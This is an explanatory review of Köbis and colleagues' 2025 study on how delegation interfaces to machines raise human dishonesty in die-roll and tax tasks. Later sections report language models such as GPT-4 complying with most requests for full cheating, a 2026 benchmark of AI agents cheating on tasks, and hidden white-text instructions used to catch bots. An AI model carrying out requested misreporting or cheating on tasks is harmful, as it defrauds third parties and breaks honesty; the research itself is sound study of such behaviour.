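# How delegation interfaces affect human dishonesty: the 2025 Nature study by Nils Köbis and colleagues

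## What the study asked and how it measured cheating

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave less honestly when they delegate a paid task to a machine than when they do it themselves. In their die-roll experiments, about 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15% were honest when they had a machine do it by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Interpreting that gap requires knowing what participants could gain by lying and what the researchers counted as a lie.

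In economics, a principal is a person who hands over a task and keeps the profit from it, and an agent is whoever carries out the principal's instructions. Köbis and colleagues use "agent" for both software and people. They found that AI language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. They also wanted to know whether the form of the instruction, or delegation interface, affects how much cheating principals ask for. A principal might write a rule for every face of the die, pick an example dataset for the machine to learn from, or set the dial. The researchers predicted that fewer people would stay honest with the dataset and the dial, because both let a principal get dishonest reports without spelling out the lie.

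### Origins of the project

Nils Köbis and Zoe Rahwan contributed equally as first authors, and Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan jointly supervised the study, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Köbis is a behavioural scientist at the University of Duisburg-Essen who wrote his doctoral thesis on the social psychology of corruption. Zoe Rahwan studies moral decisions at the Max Planck institute in Berlin and has 15 years of policy-making experience. Bonnefon works at the Toulouse School of Economics, and Iyad Rahwan directs the Berlin institute's Center for Humans and Machines.

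The team began in 2022. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan recalls that they had no idea then how quickly handing tasks to AI would become common. The date probably explains why the first experiments use rules, training data and a dial, and only later ones use written prompts to a chatbot.

Köbis, Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan had already raised the idea in a 2021 review, *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, which set out four roles in which AI might lead people to behave badly. An AI system can be a role model whose conduct people copy, an advisor that recommends a course of action, a partner in a joint misdeed, or a delegate that carries out the misdeed for someone. On the evidence then available, they doubted that AI role models and advisors corrupt people any more than human ones do. Partners and delegates worried them more, since people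 can profit from what these do and still feel good about themselves. They pointed out that people who delegate wrongdoing seldom order it outright, but name the result they want and avoid asking how the delegate gets it. This is easier when the delegate is an algorithm whose workings nobody can follow.

Much of this was conjecture in 2021, as the review acknowledged. It called for experiments in which people face a real temptation, instead of surveys about what they would want an algorithm to do. The 2025 study is such an experiment for the role of delegate, and *Delegation to AI*, a project page on Iyad Rahwan's website, rahwan.me, lists the two papers together. A preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, appeared between them. Its abstract described principals who could induce dishonesty "without telling the machine what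 to do". In *Nature* the phrase became "precisely what to do", which seems fairer because a principal who turns a dial to profit has given the machine some instruction.

### Earlier experiments with human intermediaries

The suspicion that people might behave less ethically when they delegate to a machine comes largely from experiments in which they delegated to another person. Several of them use a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the recipient has no say. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had principals either make that decision repeatedly themselves or hire agents to make it for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals could feel less responsible for the outcome, and agents could feel that they were only carrying out orders.

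Delegation also changes whom other people blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of five points each or an unfair one that gave nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the two receivers. He could also let the second player choose. In some versions, a receiver could then give up one point to take away as many as seven from the others. When the second player made the unfair choice, receivers punished mainly that player and barely punished the dictator who had delegated. Dictators seem to have anticipated this, since the share who delegated was three times as high when receivers could punish as when they could not.

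One variant of that experiment is closer to delegating to a machine. Dictators could leave the choice to a die, which gave the unfair split with a probability of 0.4. Doing so reduced the blame they received, though by less than delegating to a person did. So even a device with no intentions of its own can make the person who used it seem less responsible, at least to those who lose out.

The die-roll task tests lying rather than selfish division of money, and its closest precedent is *Avoiding lying* (Erat, 2013). Erat found that a significant fraction of people employed an agent to deceive someone even though they could have told the lie themselves, and that more people did so when the lie would hurt its victim more. That pattern fits a wish to keep one's distance from the lie, but people might also delegate because they dislike making decisions. Gawn and Innes designed the experiments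 in *Lying through others* (2019) to separate these explanations. Their participants were still more willing to lie through a delegate than directly when the alternative explanations were controlled for.

The evidence is mixed. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let principals choose whether to delegate the decision in a dictator game. Principals who kept the decision gave receivers less than agents gave when principals delegated, probably because people who are comfortable being selfish in person have little use for an agent. Any experiment on delegation therefore has to separate the effect of delegating from differences in who chooses to delegate. Köbis and colleagues did this by making delegation compulsory in their first study and optional in their second.

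### The die-roll task

In the self-report condition, which serves as the comparison, a participant sees a die roll on a computer screen and types in the number. The participant does this ten times. The instructions tell participants to report the number they saw and explain that reporting a 1 pays one US cent, a 2 pays two cents, and so on up to six cents for a 6. In the delegation conditions, the principal instructs a machine, and the machine makes the ten reports.

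Every participant faced the same ten rolls, in the order 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3. They add up to 35, the average total for ten rolls of a fair die. An honest participant therefore earned 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time earned 60, so misreporting the eight rolls that were not sixes could add at most 25 cents. Because the sequence was fixed, differences between groups' reports cannot be due to luck with the die.

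Köbis and colleagues sorted participants into three classes:

- Honesty: every report matches the roll.
- Partial cheating: the reports add up to more than the rolls, but are not all sixes.
- Full cheating: every report is a six.

The middle category, partial cheaters, ranges from a participant who reported a single 1 as a 2, gaining one cent, to one who claimed 59 cents. The researchers therefore also analyzed the reported numbers as a continuous measure, and the main findings of the first two studies held.

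When a machine did the reporting, they applied the same labels to what the principal had asked for. With rules, they looked at the numbers the principal told the machine to report, and with training data, at the reports in the dataset the principal chose. On the dial, "maximize accuracy" counts as honesty, "maximize profit" as full cheating, and the five settings in between as partial cheating. The 15% in the headline result is thus the share of people who requested honest reports, whatever the machine then reported. That is sensible for a study of human intentions, but it puts two rather different acts on one scale. Someone who types "6" under a picture of a 3 makes a false statement, while a principal who moves the dial one notch away from accuracy makes a request without stating its exact consequences, and may not have thought them through.

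### What the task can and cannot reveal

In the classic form of the task, participants roll a real die where nobody else can see it. Researchers can then tell whether a group reported more high numbers than chance would produce, but not which individuals lied. In this study, the roll appeared on a screen and the computer recorded it, so the researchers could compare each report with the number the participant saw. This record let them sort individuals into honest people, partial cheaters and full cheaters.

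Because the die rolls were shown on screen and recorded, participants could work out that a lie would be visible. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that on-screen rolls tend to make reports more honest. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval (2018), in *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field*, offer a reason: among people who cheat in daily life, those who care about their social image cheat less when the experimenter can check on them afterwards. The 95% honesty rate is therefore probably higher than it would have been with a die rolled in private, and a lower rate would have left less room for honesty to fall when participants delegated. Visibility alone cannot explain the fall, though, since the researchers could see the rules, datasets and dial settings just as well as the typed reports. These may differ in how bad they look to an observer or to the participant.

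The task involves only a few cents on a research website, but there is evidence that people's conduct in it is related to their conduct elsewhere. Dai and colleagues recruited public transport passengers and found that honesty in laboratory tasks correlated with honesty about paying the fare. Köbis and colleagues also cite research linking behavior in the task to misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

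These correlations support using the task to measure how readily a person will lie for money. They do not prove that this readiness is a fixed trait, because Dai and colleagues also found that fare dodgers who had just been fined behaved more honestly in the laboratory than other fare dodgers, except when the task came with a context. The correlations also do not validate the delegated versions of the task. Researchers would have to test directly whether people who set the dial to profit also misuse tools such as pricing software at work.

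### The four main studies

According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the project included 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. Most of the evidence on principals comes from four main studies.

| Study | Task | Principals and self-reporters | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Die rolls | 597 | Self-report, rules, training data and the dial, with delegation compulsory |
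| 2 | Die rolls | 801 | The same four conditions, with delegation optional |
| 3 | Die rolls | 390 | Self-report and written instructions to a human and to a machine |
| 4 | Declaring income for tax | 695 | The same as in study 3 |

In studies 1 and 2, each participant took part in one condition. In studies 3 and 4, each participant completed all three conditions: reporting for themselves, writing instructions for a human agent and writing instructions for a machine. Other participants then acted as the human agents (975 in study 3 and 869 in study 4), and others rated how dishonest the instructions sounded.

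The team recruited everyone through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They aimed for samples that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, except for the 98 raters in study 3, a group too small for the platform's quotas. The quotas did not cover education, and in study 1, for example, 88% of participants had some qualification beyond high school. All the samples were American, so the study did not test whether people in other countries would react to the interfaces in the same way.

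The researchers preregistered all the studies with human participants, meaning they recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance. They therefore made their central prediction, that people would be less honest with training data and the dial than with rules or self-report, before seeing the results.

The researchers also avoided deception. In studies 1 and 2, participants who delegated actually instructed a simple algorithm, which produced reports from their instructions. In studies 3 and 4, the written instructions went to real people and real language models. Avoiding deception matters in research on honesty because participants who suspect that the machine is fake have less reason to treat their instruction as a real act with a real payoff.

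Study 4 also tested a more familiar kind of cheating, tax evasion. Participants reported income they had earned and paid part of it as a tax that went to the Red Cross. Principals in this study gave only written instructions, so the comparison between rules, training data and the dial comes only from the die-roll task.

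## How rules, training data and goals changed the rate of cheating

Principals in studies 1 and 2 instructed the machine through rules, training data or the dial. Köbis and colleagues did not expect people to know these interfaces, so they explained each one beforehand with text and a looping animation.

### What principals did with each interface

In the rule-based interface, the principal specifies which number the machine must report for each of the six faces of the die. The machine applies these rules exactly.

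Suppose a principal tells the machine to report every 3 as a 6 and every 4 as a 5, and leaves the other rules truthful. If the rolls are 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1, 3, the machine reports 6, 6, 6, 1, 5, 5, 6, 6, 1, 6. The principal earns 48 cents, 13 more than honest reporting would have earned. This counts as partial cheating, and it required the principal to write two plainly false rules.

Supervised learning means training a machine on examples that pair an input with the desired output. In the supervised learning interface, the principal picked one of three example datasets, each pairing die rolls with someone's reports. The reports always matched the rolls in the honest dataset, were sometimes higher but never lower in the partly dishonest one, and were always six in the fully dishonest one. Each dataset contained ten rolls but only five reports. The researchers left out the other five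 to create some of the uncertainty of delegating and because programmers rarely inspect all the data they use.

The algorithm behind this interface worked with probabilities. The researchers had earlier paid 96 people to do the die-roll task themselves, and the algorithm adjusted new rolls using the gaps between what these people rolled and what they reported. With the honest dataset, it changed nothing. With the middle dataset, it made moderate, random changes, so it could report one 3 truthfully and turn the next into a 5. A principal who chose this dataset might also have ended up with 48 cents for the same ten rolls, but could not have known the amount in advance. With the fully dishonest dataset, the changes were larger and tended towards all sixes but did not always produce them, so a principal who asked for full cheating could receive somewhat less than the maximum of 60 cents.

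In the goal-based interface, the principal sets a dial and the algorithm translates the setting into a target total. It then picks one of the ten numbers at random, moves it up or down, and repeats this until the numbers add up to the target. Köbis and colleagues give only the ends of the range, 35 and 60. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues modelled a seven-setting dial on this one and list its totals in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*: 35, 39, 43, 48, 52, 56 and 60. The midpoint thus pays 48 cents, which is 13 cents more than honest reporting and the same as the two false rules. One series that reaches this total is 6, 6, 5, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5, 3, 5, in which eight of the ten reports are false. Principals in studies 1 and 2 saw no totals or sample reports when they chose a setting, and only the two ends of the dial had labels.

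The example shows that the interfaces differ in how much lying they require, as well as in how vague they are. To claim the maximum, a self-reporter has to type eight false numbers and a rule-writer has to enter false rules for five faces of the die, while a principal with the dial only has to move it once. If people cheat more with the dial, it could be because the dial hides the lie or because it takes less lying. Engelmann and colleagues similarly object that the ways of instructing the machine differ too much between the conditions to isolate a psychological cause.

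### How many principals stayed honest

In both studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to the four conditions. For study 2, where delegation was optional, the table includes only participants in the delegation conditions who chose to delegate. The percentages in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each estimated rate is.

| Condition | Honest, both studies | Study 1: participants (interval) | Study 2: participants (interval) |
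|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | about 95% | 152 (90–98%) | 205 (93–99%) |
| Rules | about 75% | 142 (67–81%) | 104 (67–84%) |
| Training data | about 50% | 150 (43–60%) | 103 (37–58%) |
| Dial | about 15% | 153 (8–19%) | 99 (10–25%) |

The differences between conditions remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The results mostly fit their prediction that people would be less honest when the interface let them avoid stating the lie explicitly.

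Köbis and colleagues did not expect the result for rules. They had reasoned that writing a dishonest rule would feel about as wrong as lying in person, but about a quarter of the rule-writers cheated, compared with one in twenty self-reporters. Plausible deniability cannot explain this, since a principal who writes that a 3 should become a 6 has explicitly asked for a false report. Handing over the task seems to have made some people less honest even when their instructions were explicit. Perhaps it is easier to falsify 3s in general than to look at a particular 3 on the screen and type something else, but the study did not test this.

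For the main statistical test, the researchers pooled the training-data and dial conditions into one group and the self-report and rules conditions into another. The odds of cheating, meaning the share who cheated divided by the share who did not, were 12.6 times as high in the first group in study 1 and 20.1 times as high in study 2. The difference looks less dramatic in percentages. In study 1, 68% of participants who used training data or the dial cheated, compared with 15% of those who self-reported or wrote rules. In study 2, the figures were 68% and 9%.

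The vaguer interfaces had the same cheating rate in both studies, so the higher ratio in study 2 does not mean that they had a stronger effect there. The ratio was higher because self-reporters, the most honest participants, made up about two-thirds of the comparison group in study 2 and only about half in study 1. Pooling the interfaces also hides the large gap between training data and the dial, so the four separate rates are more informative than either ratio.

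The researchers also used an ordinal probit regression to test whether people cheated to a greater degree. In this model, everyone has some underlying tendency to cheat, and two thresholds on that scale separate honesty, partial cheating and full cheating. Participants with training data or the dial were significantly further along the scale in both studies. The researchers report that the threshold for partial cheating was lower than the one for full cheating, which is true of any such model and so isn't evidence about the participants. Because the model treats the effect of an interface as a shift along a single scale, it cannot show whether full cheating grew faster than partial cheating.

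Full cheating was common with the dial. Between a third and a half of the principals who cheated with it did so to the fullest extent, according to the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Since 84% to 88% of all principals with the dial cheated, between 28% and 44% of them asked for the maximum profit.

### When principals could choose whether to delegate

The researchers predicted that more participants in study 2 would delegate when the machine offered training data or the dial. Zoe Rahwan explains in an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that they expected people to want to profit without bearing the full moral burden.

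About half of the participants delegated under each interface, with 104 of 195 doing so with rules, 103 of 201 with training data, and 99 of 200 with the dial. Participants had seen how their interface worked before they decided, so ignorance of the options is unlikely to explain the similar rates. Most people probably decided whether to delegate for reasons other than cover for cheating, and those who delegated then cheated about as much as their interface made easy. However, nobody in the study could choose between interfaces, so people who want to cheat might still pick a dial over a set of rules if offered both.

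Optional delegation also makes the honesty rates harder to interpret. The 205 self-reporters in the comparison condition were selected at random, while the principals were the half who chose to delegate to a machine. If that half included more people inclined to cheat, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the interfaces.

Study 1 is the best check on self-selection, because its principals did not choose whether to delegate. If would-be cheaters had been more likely to delegate to machines in study 2, its principals should have been less honest than those in study 1, but the rates of honesty were nearly the same for every interface. The kind of self-selection that Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal found in the dictator game seems to have mattered little here. Opposite tendencies could have cancelled out, but they would have had to do so with all three interfaces.

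About 84 of the 99 people who chose to use the dial asked for some cheating. Even if all 101 who declined it had reported every roll truthfully, 42% of the 200 people offered the dial would have cheated, compared with about 5% of those who had no machine available. Self-selection cannot explain that difference, because the researchers decided at random who received the offer. The same worst-case calculation gives about 26% for training data and about 13% for rules, which is a much smaller rise.

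The calculation also suggests that an option not to delegate would cut the cheating rate with the dial roughly in half, if those who decline to delegate stay honest. Köbis and colleagues recommend always giving principals this option, or even making it the default.

### Could random choice explain the low honesty rates?

Honesty rates are hard to compare across the interfaces because each offers a different number of dishonest options. Only one of the seven dial settings counts as honest, so if principals had picked a setting at random, 14% of them would have been classed as honest. Only one of the three datasets counts as honest, so random choice there would give 33%. These two percentages are simple arithmetic and do not come from the study.

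The observed rate for training data was about 50%, and the confidence intervals in both studies lie entirely above 33%. For the dial, the rate was about 15%, and both intervals include 14%, the rate one would expect from people who had no idea what the dial did. The dial result is the most striking in the study, but on its own it does not show that people wanted to cheat.

A principal who filled in the rules at random would have a 1 in 46,656 chance of matching all six faces, and a single mistake is enough to make an honest principal look dishonest. Carelessness might therefore explain a little of the gap between rules and self-report, though people who self-reported typed ten numbers and so also had many chances to make mistakes.

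Köbis and colleagues ran several checks, including an analysis of the reported numbers that gave the same main findings. This analysis addresses the complaint that the classes are too coarse because they count as partial cheaters both a principal who moves the dial one notch from accuracy, gaining 4 cents, and one who stops a notch short of maximum profit, gaining 21. It does much less to address the possibility that principals chose at random. The seven target totals average 47.6, so principals who set the dial at random would also have earned, on average, over 12 cents more than honest ones. Random rules would have produced an average total of about 35, the same as honesty. Random choice would therefore make the dial look more dishonest than rules, whether cheating is measured by class or by reported numbers.

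In supplemental study A, a comprehension check, the researchers asked other participants what they expected a machine to do after training on each of the three datasets. The most common answer was correct for every dataset. Misunderstanding therefore probably does not explain most of the dishonest choices of training data, although a minority of participants may have been confused. The check did not cover the dial, where misunderstanding is a greater concern.

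In supplemental study B, the researchers relabeled the ends of the dial "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and the results stayed much the same. This is useful because some principals might have taken "accuracy" in the original labels to mean how well the machine works. But the new dial still had only one honest setting, so principals who chose at random would usually have picked a dishonest one. The new labels also no longer mentioned accurate reporting, so principals had to infer that giving profit no priority meant telling the truth.

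Study 2 provides some indirect evidence that confusion about the dial did not cause many of the low honesty scores in study 1. Anyone who wanted to be honest but found the dial baffling could have typed in the numbers there instead. If many of the low scores had come from such people, honesty should have risen clearly in study 2, but it hardly rose.

The best evidence comes from where principals set the dial. If they had chosen at random, 14% would have selected maximum profit, but the actual share was two to three times that. Engelmann and colleagues later found similar clustering. Among their participants who saw the accuracy and profit labels, 31% chose full profit and 20% chose the exact midpoint. People may choose the midpoint as a compromise between honesty and money or because they do not much care, but the cluster at full profit is difficult to explain as indifference.

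Inattention may well have affected some choices, especially in the middle of the dial, but it cannot have produced most of the effect. Suppose some principals set the dial at random and the rest were as honest as the rule-writers, at 75%. For overall honesty to fall to 15%, about 99% of principals would have had to choose at random, and then only about 14% would have chosen maximum profit.

The share of principals who chose maximum profit is therefore a safer measure of the dial's effect than the 15% who stayed honest, because it does not depend on treating a one-notch move of the dial as a lie. The effect is still large by this measure. At least 28% of principals with the dial set it to maximum profit, while only about 5% of self-reporters cheated at all.

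## What people asked of machines and of human agents in written instructions

Nobody instructs another person by setting a dial or picking a training dataset, so studies 1 and 2 could not show whether people ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human. Written instructions allow that comparison because they can take the same form for a person and a chatbot. If requests about the same task then differ systematically, the likely reason is who will receive them. Köbis and colleagues made this comparison with die rolls in study 3 and with a tax declaration in study 4. They predicted that principals would request less dishonesty from human agents than from machines. The die-roll results did not support this prediction, and the tax results supported it only weakly.

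### Instructions for reporting die rolls

The 390 participants in study 3a reported for themselves, instructed a machine agent and instructed a human agent, in random order. They knew that one of the three sets of reports, chosen at random, would determine their bonus, so they had a reason to take each one seriously. Instructions had to be at least eight characters long.

Before starting, participants watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest reporting. The chatbot video showed it carrying out different instructions that the researchers took from a pilot study, in which some people had only hinted at cheating. The videos demonstrated cheating for all three conditions, so they probably do not explain any differences between the conditions. They may have made cheating seem more acceptable in general, or given people the idea of hinting.

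Free text is harder to classify than a dial setting, and the researchers used three methods. First, they reminded principals of what they had written, showed them ten rolls and asked which numbers they had wanted the agent to report. Second, GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, classified every instruction as honest, partial cheating or full cheating. Third, 98 human raters did the same. Neither GPT-4 nor the raters knew whether an instruction was meant for a person or a machine. In the table, the figures for full cheating are the difference between the other two columns.

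| Who classified the instructions | Partial cheating | Full cheating | Any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principals themselves | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| Human raters | 25% | 15% | 40% |

The raters' higher total comes entirely from partial cheating. Principals may have played down what they wanted when the researchers asked them, a bias that Köbis and colleagues acknowledge. The raters may also have read dishonesty into instructions that were merely unclear. Only a fifth of the instructions received a second rating, so a single rater usually decided how an instruction was classified.

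Some instructions were open to interpretation. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes a participant in the die-roll task who told the agent to do what it thought was right and added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The participant could insist this asked for honesty, but few readers would take it that way. Other instructions were explicit, including one quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that ends with "please cheat for the maximum".

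The classes record how much cheating principals asked for, but not how openly they asked. A principal who wanted all sixes and told the agent to earn as much as possible would count as a full cheater without mentioning a lie. The 25% figure therefore doesn't show how many people preferred a hint to a plain order. It is about the same as the cheating rate with rules and well below the rates with training data and the dial, even though people can be as vague as they like in writing.

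Principals did not ask machines for significantly more cheating than they asked of humans. The test based on their own account gave P = 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if there were no real difference. The usual cutoff is 5%. A second test, which distinguished partial from full cheating, gave P = 0.70. Ratings by GPT-4 and by humans also showed no significant difference. Of 110 requests for full cheating, 55 appear to have gone to machines and 55 to humans.

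This is reasonable evidence against a large difference, but the design may have hidden a small one. Someone who has just typed an instruction for a chatbot may write much the same thing to a person, to be consistent or to save effort. An experiment in which each participant instructed only one kind of agent would avoid this problem but would need more participants to detect a difference of the same size.

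### Instructions for declaring income

Study 4a used a type of tax game that researchers have run for over four decades. Participants first earned money by sorting even and odd numbers, with more pay for speed and accuracy. They then had to declare their income and pay 35% of the declared amount in tax, which the researchers passed on to the Red Cross. As in study 3a, participants declared their income in all three ways, in random order.

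At the 35% tax rate, a participant who earned 100 units keeps 65 by declaring everything, 82.5 by declaring half and 100 by declaring nothing. Each undeclared unit lets the participant keep 0.35 units that would otherwise go to the Red Cross. A false die-roll report takes no money from a charity, because the researchers fund the payment. Participants' average support for the Red Cross was 5.7 on a seven-point scale.

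The researchers recruited 993 people but analyzed only 695. They removed 41 as probable bots, which they identified partly by adding a request to name hazelnut as a favorite ice cream flavor to the feedback question, in white text on a white background that human readers couldn't see. They removed another 257 because their instructions to the agent made no sense. Most of these participants had misunderstood the task and asked the agent to apply the tax, report the tax or change the tax rate, when its only job was to declare an income.

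Losing 30% of the sample is a serious problem. Everyone who remained had instructed both human and machine agents, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created a difference between the two. But they do make the overall level of cheating less certain, because some excluded instructions, such as a request to change the tax rate, might have been clumsy attempts to pay less.

Here the principals reported wanting machines to declare less of their income than human agents, on average 82.9% versus 85.0% (P = 0.001). They were also more likely to want at least some cheating from a machine. On 100 units of income, the difference in declared income would reduce the tax by about 0.7 units, or roughly 2.5% of what the Red Cross would have received through human agents.

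Readers of the instructions did not detect this difference. Three human raters judged each pair of instructions, a more careful procedure than in study 3, and their classifications did not differ significantly between the two agents. GPT-4's classifications did not either. The three classes may be too coarse to show the difference, since requests to declare 80% and 70% both count as partial cheating. Or the principals may have written much the same thing to both agents and named a lower figure for the machine only later, when the researchers asked what they had intended. In that case the difference would have little practical effect, because an agent receives only the text.

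Köbis and colleagues call the difference small but argue that even two percentage points of tax compliance can add up to a lot of lost revenue. That is true of a national tax system if the same gap appears there, but real taxpayers face audits and penalties, and many would otherwise do their own taxes rather than instruct another person. For them, it is more relevant to compare using software with filing alone. The results support little more than the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary that the two tasks gave "some evidence" of worse intentions towards AI.

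### What the agents did with the requests

The human agents did not know whether the principal had written for a person or a machine. They earned a bonus for matching what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Even so, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, they complied with only 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task. GPT-4 complied with 93% and 61%. Both followed honest instructions in over 96% of cases. In the die-roll task, about 14 in every 100 principals asked for full cheating, whether the agent was a human or a machine. At these compliance rates, human agents would carry out about six of those 14 requests and GPT-4 about 13.

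The researchers then added warnings to the instructions for four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and the other three complied with 98%. Reminders that dishonesty is wrong usually reduced compliance, but the most effective warning was a ban on misreporting the die rolls or the income, placed at the end of the principal's message. In the die-roll task, it was the only warning that mostly stopped the three newer models from cheating. But it is hard to use in practice, because someone who wants to cheat has no reason to add it, and a company that added it automatically would need a separate ban for every task.

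These model versions date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. *CheatBench* (2026) measured how often AI agents cheat on tasks where the instructions assume honesty. Adding "Don't cheat!" lowered the average cheating score of GPT-6 Astra from 47.4% to 2.8%, and that of Claude Fable 5.1 from 46.0% to 13.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. So some current models respond well to a short ban that does not name the task, which would be much easier to apply widely. But nobody had asked these models to cheat, so the scores do not show what they would do if the user wanted them to cheat.

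### Choosing an agent by its record

People can also delegate dishonesty without writing instructions, by picking an agent that is likely to cheat. In supplemental study C, Köbis and colleagues showed principals the past die-roll reports of human and machine agents and let them choose an agent. Principals preferred dishonest agents of both kinds and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

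A difference between humans and machines appeared here, at the extreme where the written die-roll instructions had shown none. Principals may have felt more comfortable hiring a dishonest machine than a dishonest person. They may also have expected the machine to repeat its record more reliably, making it the better choice for anyone who wanted all sixes. The choice alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

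Later research has compared human and machine delegates in other moral decisions. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked participants to choose between real donations of $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could make the choice themselves or delegate it, and the researchers decided at random whether the available delegate was an AI or another participant. Among 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

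That experiment measured how often people delegate, while studies 3 and 4 measured what they ask for when they do. The participants had nothing to gain from either donation, and the students most often said they used the AI because it would decide better, so the results do not show that people would ask an AI to cheat more. They do suggest that people could delegate moral decisions to a machine more often than to a human, even if they ask the same of both.

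In a dictator game in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged unfair offers to be less socially appropriate when they came from a machine acting for someone than when they came from a human. People who worry about how others see them would then have some reason to request less unfair behavior from a machine than from a human, which might offset whatever makes such requests easier to make to a machine. Studies 3 and 4 did not test this possibility.

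### Preferring to do the task oneself

After trying all three ways of reporting, 74% of participants in each of studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do similar tasks themselves than delegate them to a human or a machine. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it.

In study 2, about half of the participants delegated when they had the choice. That figure is not directly comparable with the 74%, who were answering a question about future tasks after writing instructions. Participants in study 2 made a real decision before reporting any rolls, and they could use rules, a dataset or a dial. Writing to an agent may also seem pointless when typing ten numbers takes little time.

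The 74% figure is probably a poor guide to how often people would delegate other work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before about 45 possible uses in nine areas of life. Their wish to automate varied widely by area, and was stronger when they trusted the AI agent or expected to save money. Many were happy for an agent to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say. Completing a tax return takes far longer than declaring a single number in an experiment, so people who would rather play the tax game themselves might still hand their real taxes to a machine.

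## Whether moral distance explains the results

Principals who used a dial asked for much more cheating than those who wrote rules. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or looking dishonest to others. Most participants in studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such tasks themselves, but that preference does not explain the difference.

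### The argument from moral cost

Many people pass up money they could get by lying, and Köbis and colleagues argue that they do so partly to avoid feeling bad about it. Writing an explicit false rule should feel about as bad as lying in person, whereas training data and the dial leave the machine to fill in the details. Principals can then claim, to others or to themselves, that they never asked for a false report. This plausible deniability makes asking for one feel less bad, so more people do it.

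The term "moral distance" does not appear in the paper but comes from Zoe Rahwan, who speaks of "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions" in the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the institute's interview, Rahwan compares shoplifting in person with sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item. The drone's owner has given a clear order and could hardly deny it, but may still feel less like a thief. Moral distance is therefore broader than plausible deniability. If distance matters, any delegation should increase cheating, whereas deniability should increase it only when the instructions are vague.

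The order of the three interfaces fits the deniability argument, since honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. All three involve delegation, so delegation itself cannot explain the differences between them. The support is modest, though, because the researchers had not predicted that honesty would be so much lower with the dial than with training data, and because people may also cheat more when it takes less work.

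### Results that fit less well

The best reply to the unexpected drop in honesty with explicit rules is that handing over the task makes cheating feel somewhat less wrong, and vague instructions make it feel even less wrong. Delegation itself would then account for about 20 of the 80 percentage points between self-report and the dial, and the interface for the other 60. This is plausible, but it explains the drop only after the fact.

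Rule-writers also decide in advance what to report for each number, while self-reporters decide one roll at a time. This difference has nothing to do with machines, but it could affect honesty. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, describe an experiment by de Melo and co-authors in which people treated others more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them, but were just as fair when they only stated in advance what they would do in each situation. The die-roll studies had no such condition. If self-reporters who had to commit to a plan also cheated about a quarter of the time, moral distance would not be needed to explain the result for rules.

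Moral distance has a harder time explaining the results for written instructions. Köbis and colleagues had listed natural language, along with training data and goals, as a way for principals to stay vague, yet dishonest requests in the die-roll task stayed near 25%. Asking principals afterwards for exact numbers may have removed some of the vagueness that makes cheating easier, but raters who saw only the text also found far less dishonesty than principals requested with the dial.

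A better reply is that the dial supplies a respectable phrase, "maximize profit", which the principal only has to accept. In an empty text box, principals who want to hint have to write the hint themselves, which probably makes them think about what they are asking for. If this is right, whether an interface gives people an innocent way to put the request matters more than how vague it allows them to be.

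Principals asked machines for little or no more dishonesty than they asked of human agents. This is compatible with the deniability argument, since a written message leaves the same room for hints whoever receives it. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that machines create a special kind of distance. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had participants share a decision in a modified dictator game with either a person or a machine. The type of partner made no difference to how responsible or guilty participants felt, and only a small and statistically insignificant difference to what they chose. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that human intermediaries already provide some moral cover, and a machine may provide no more.

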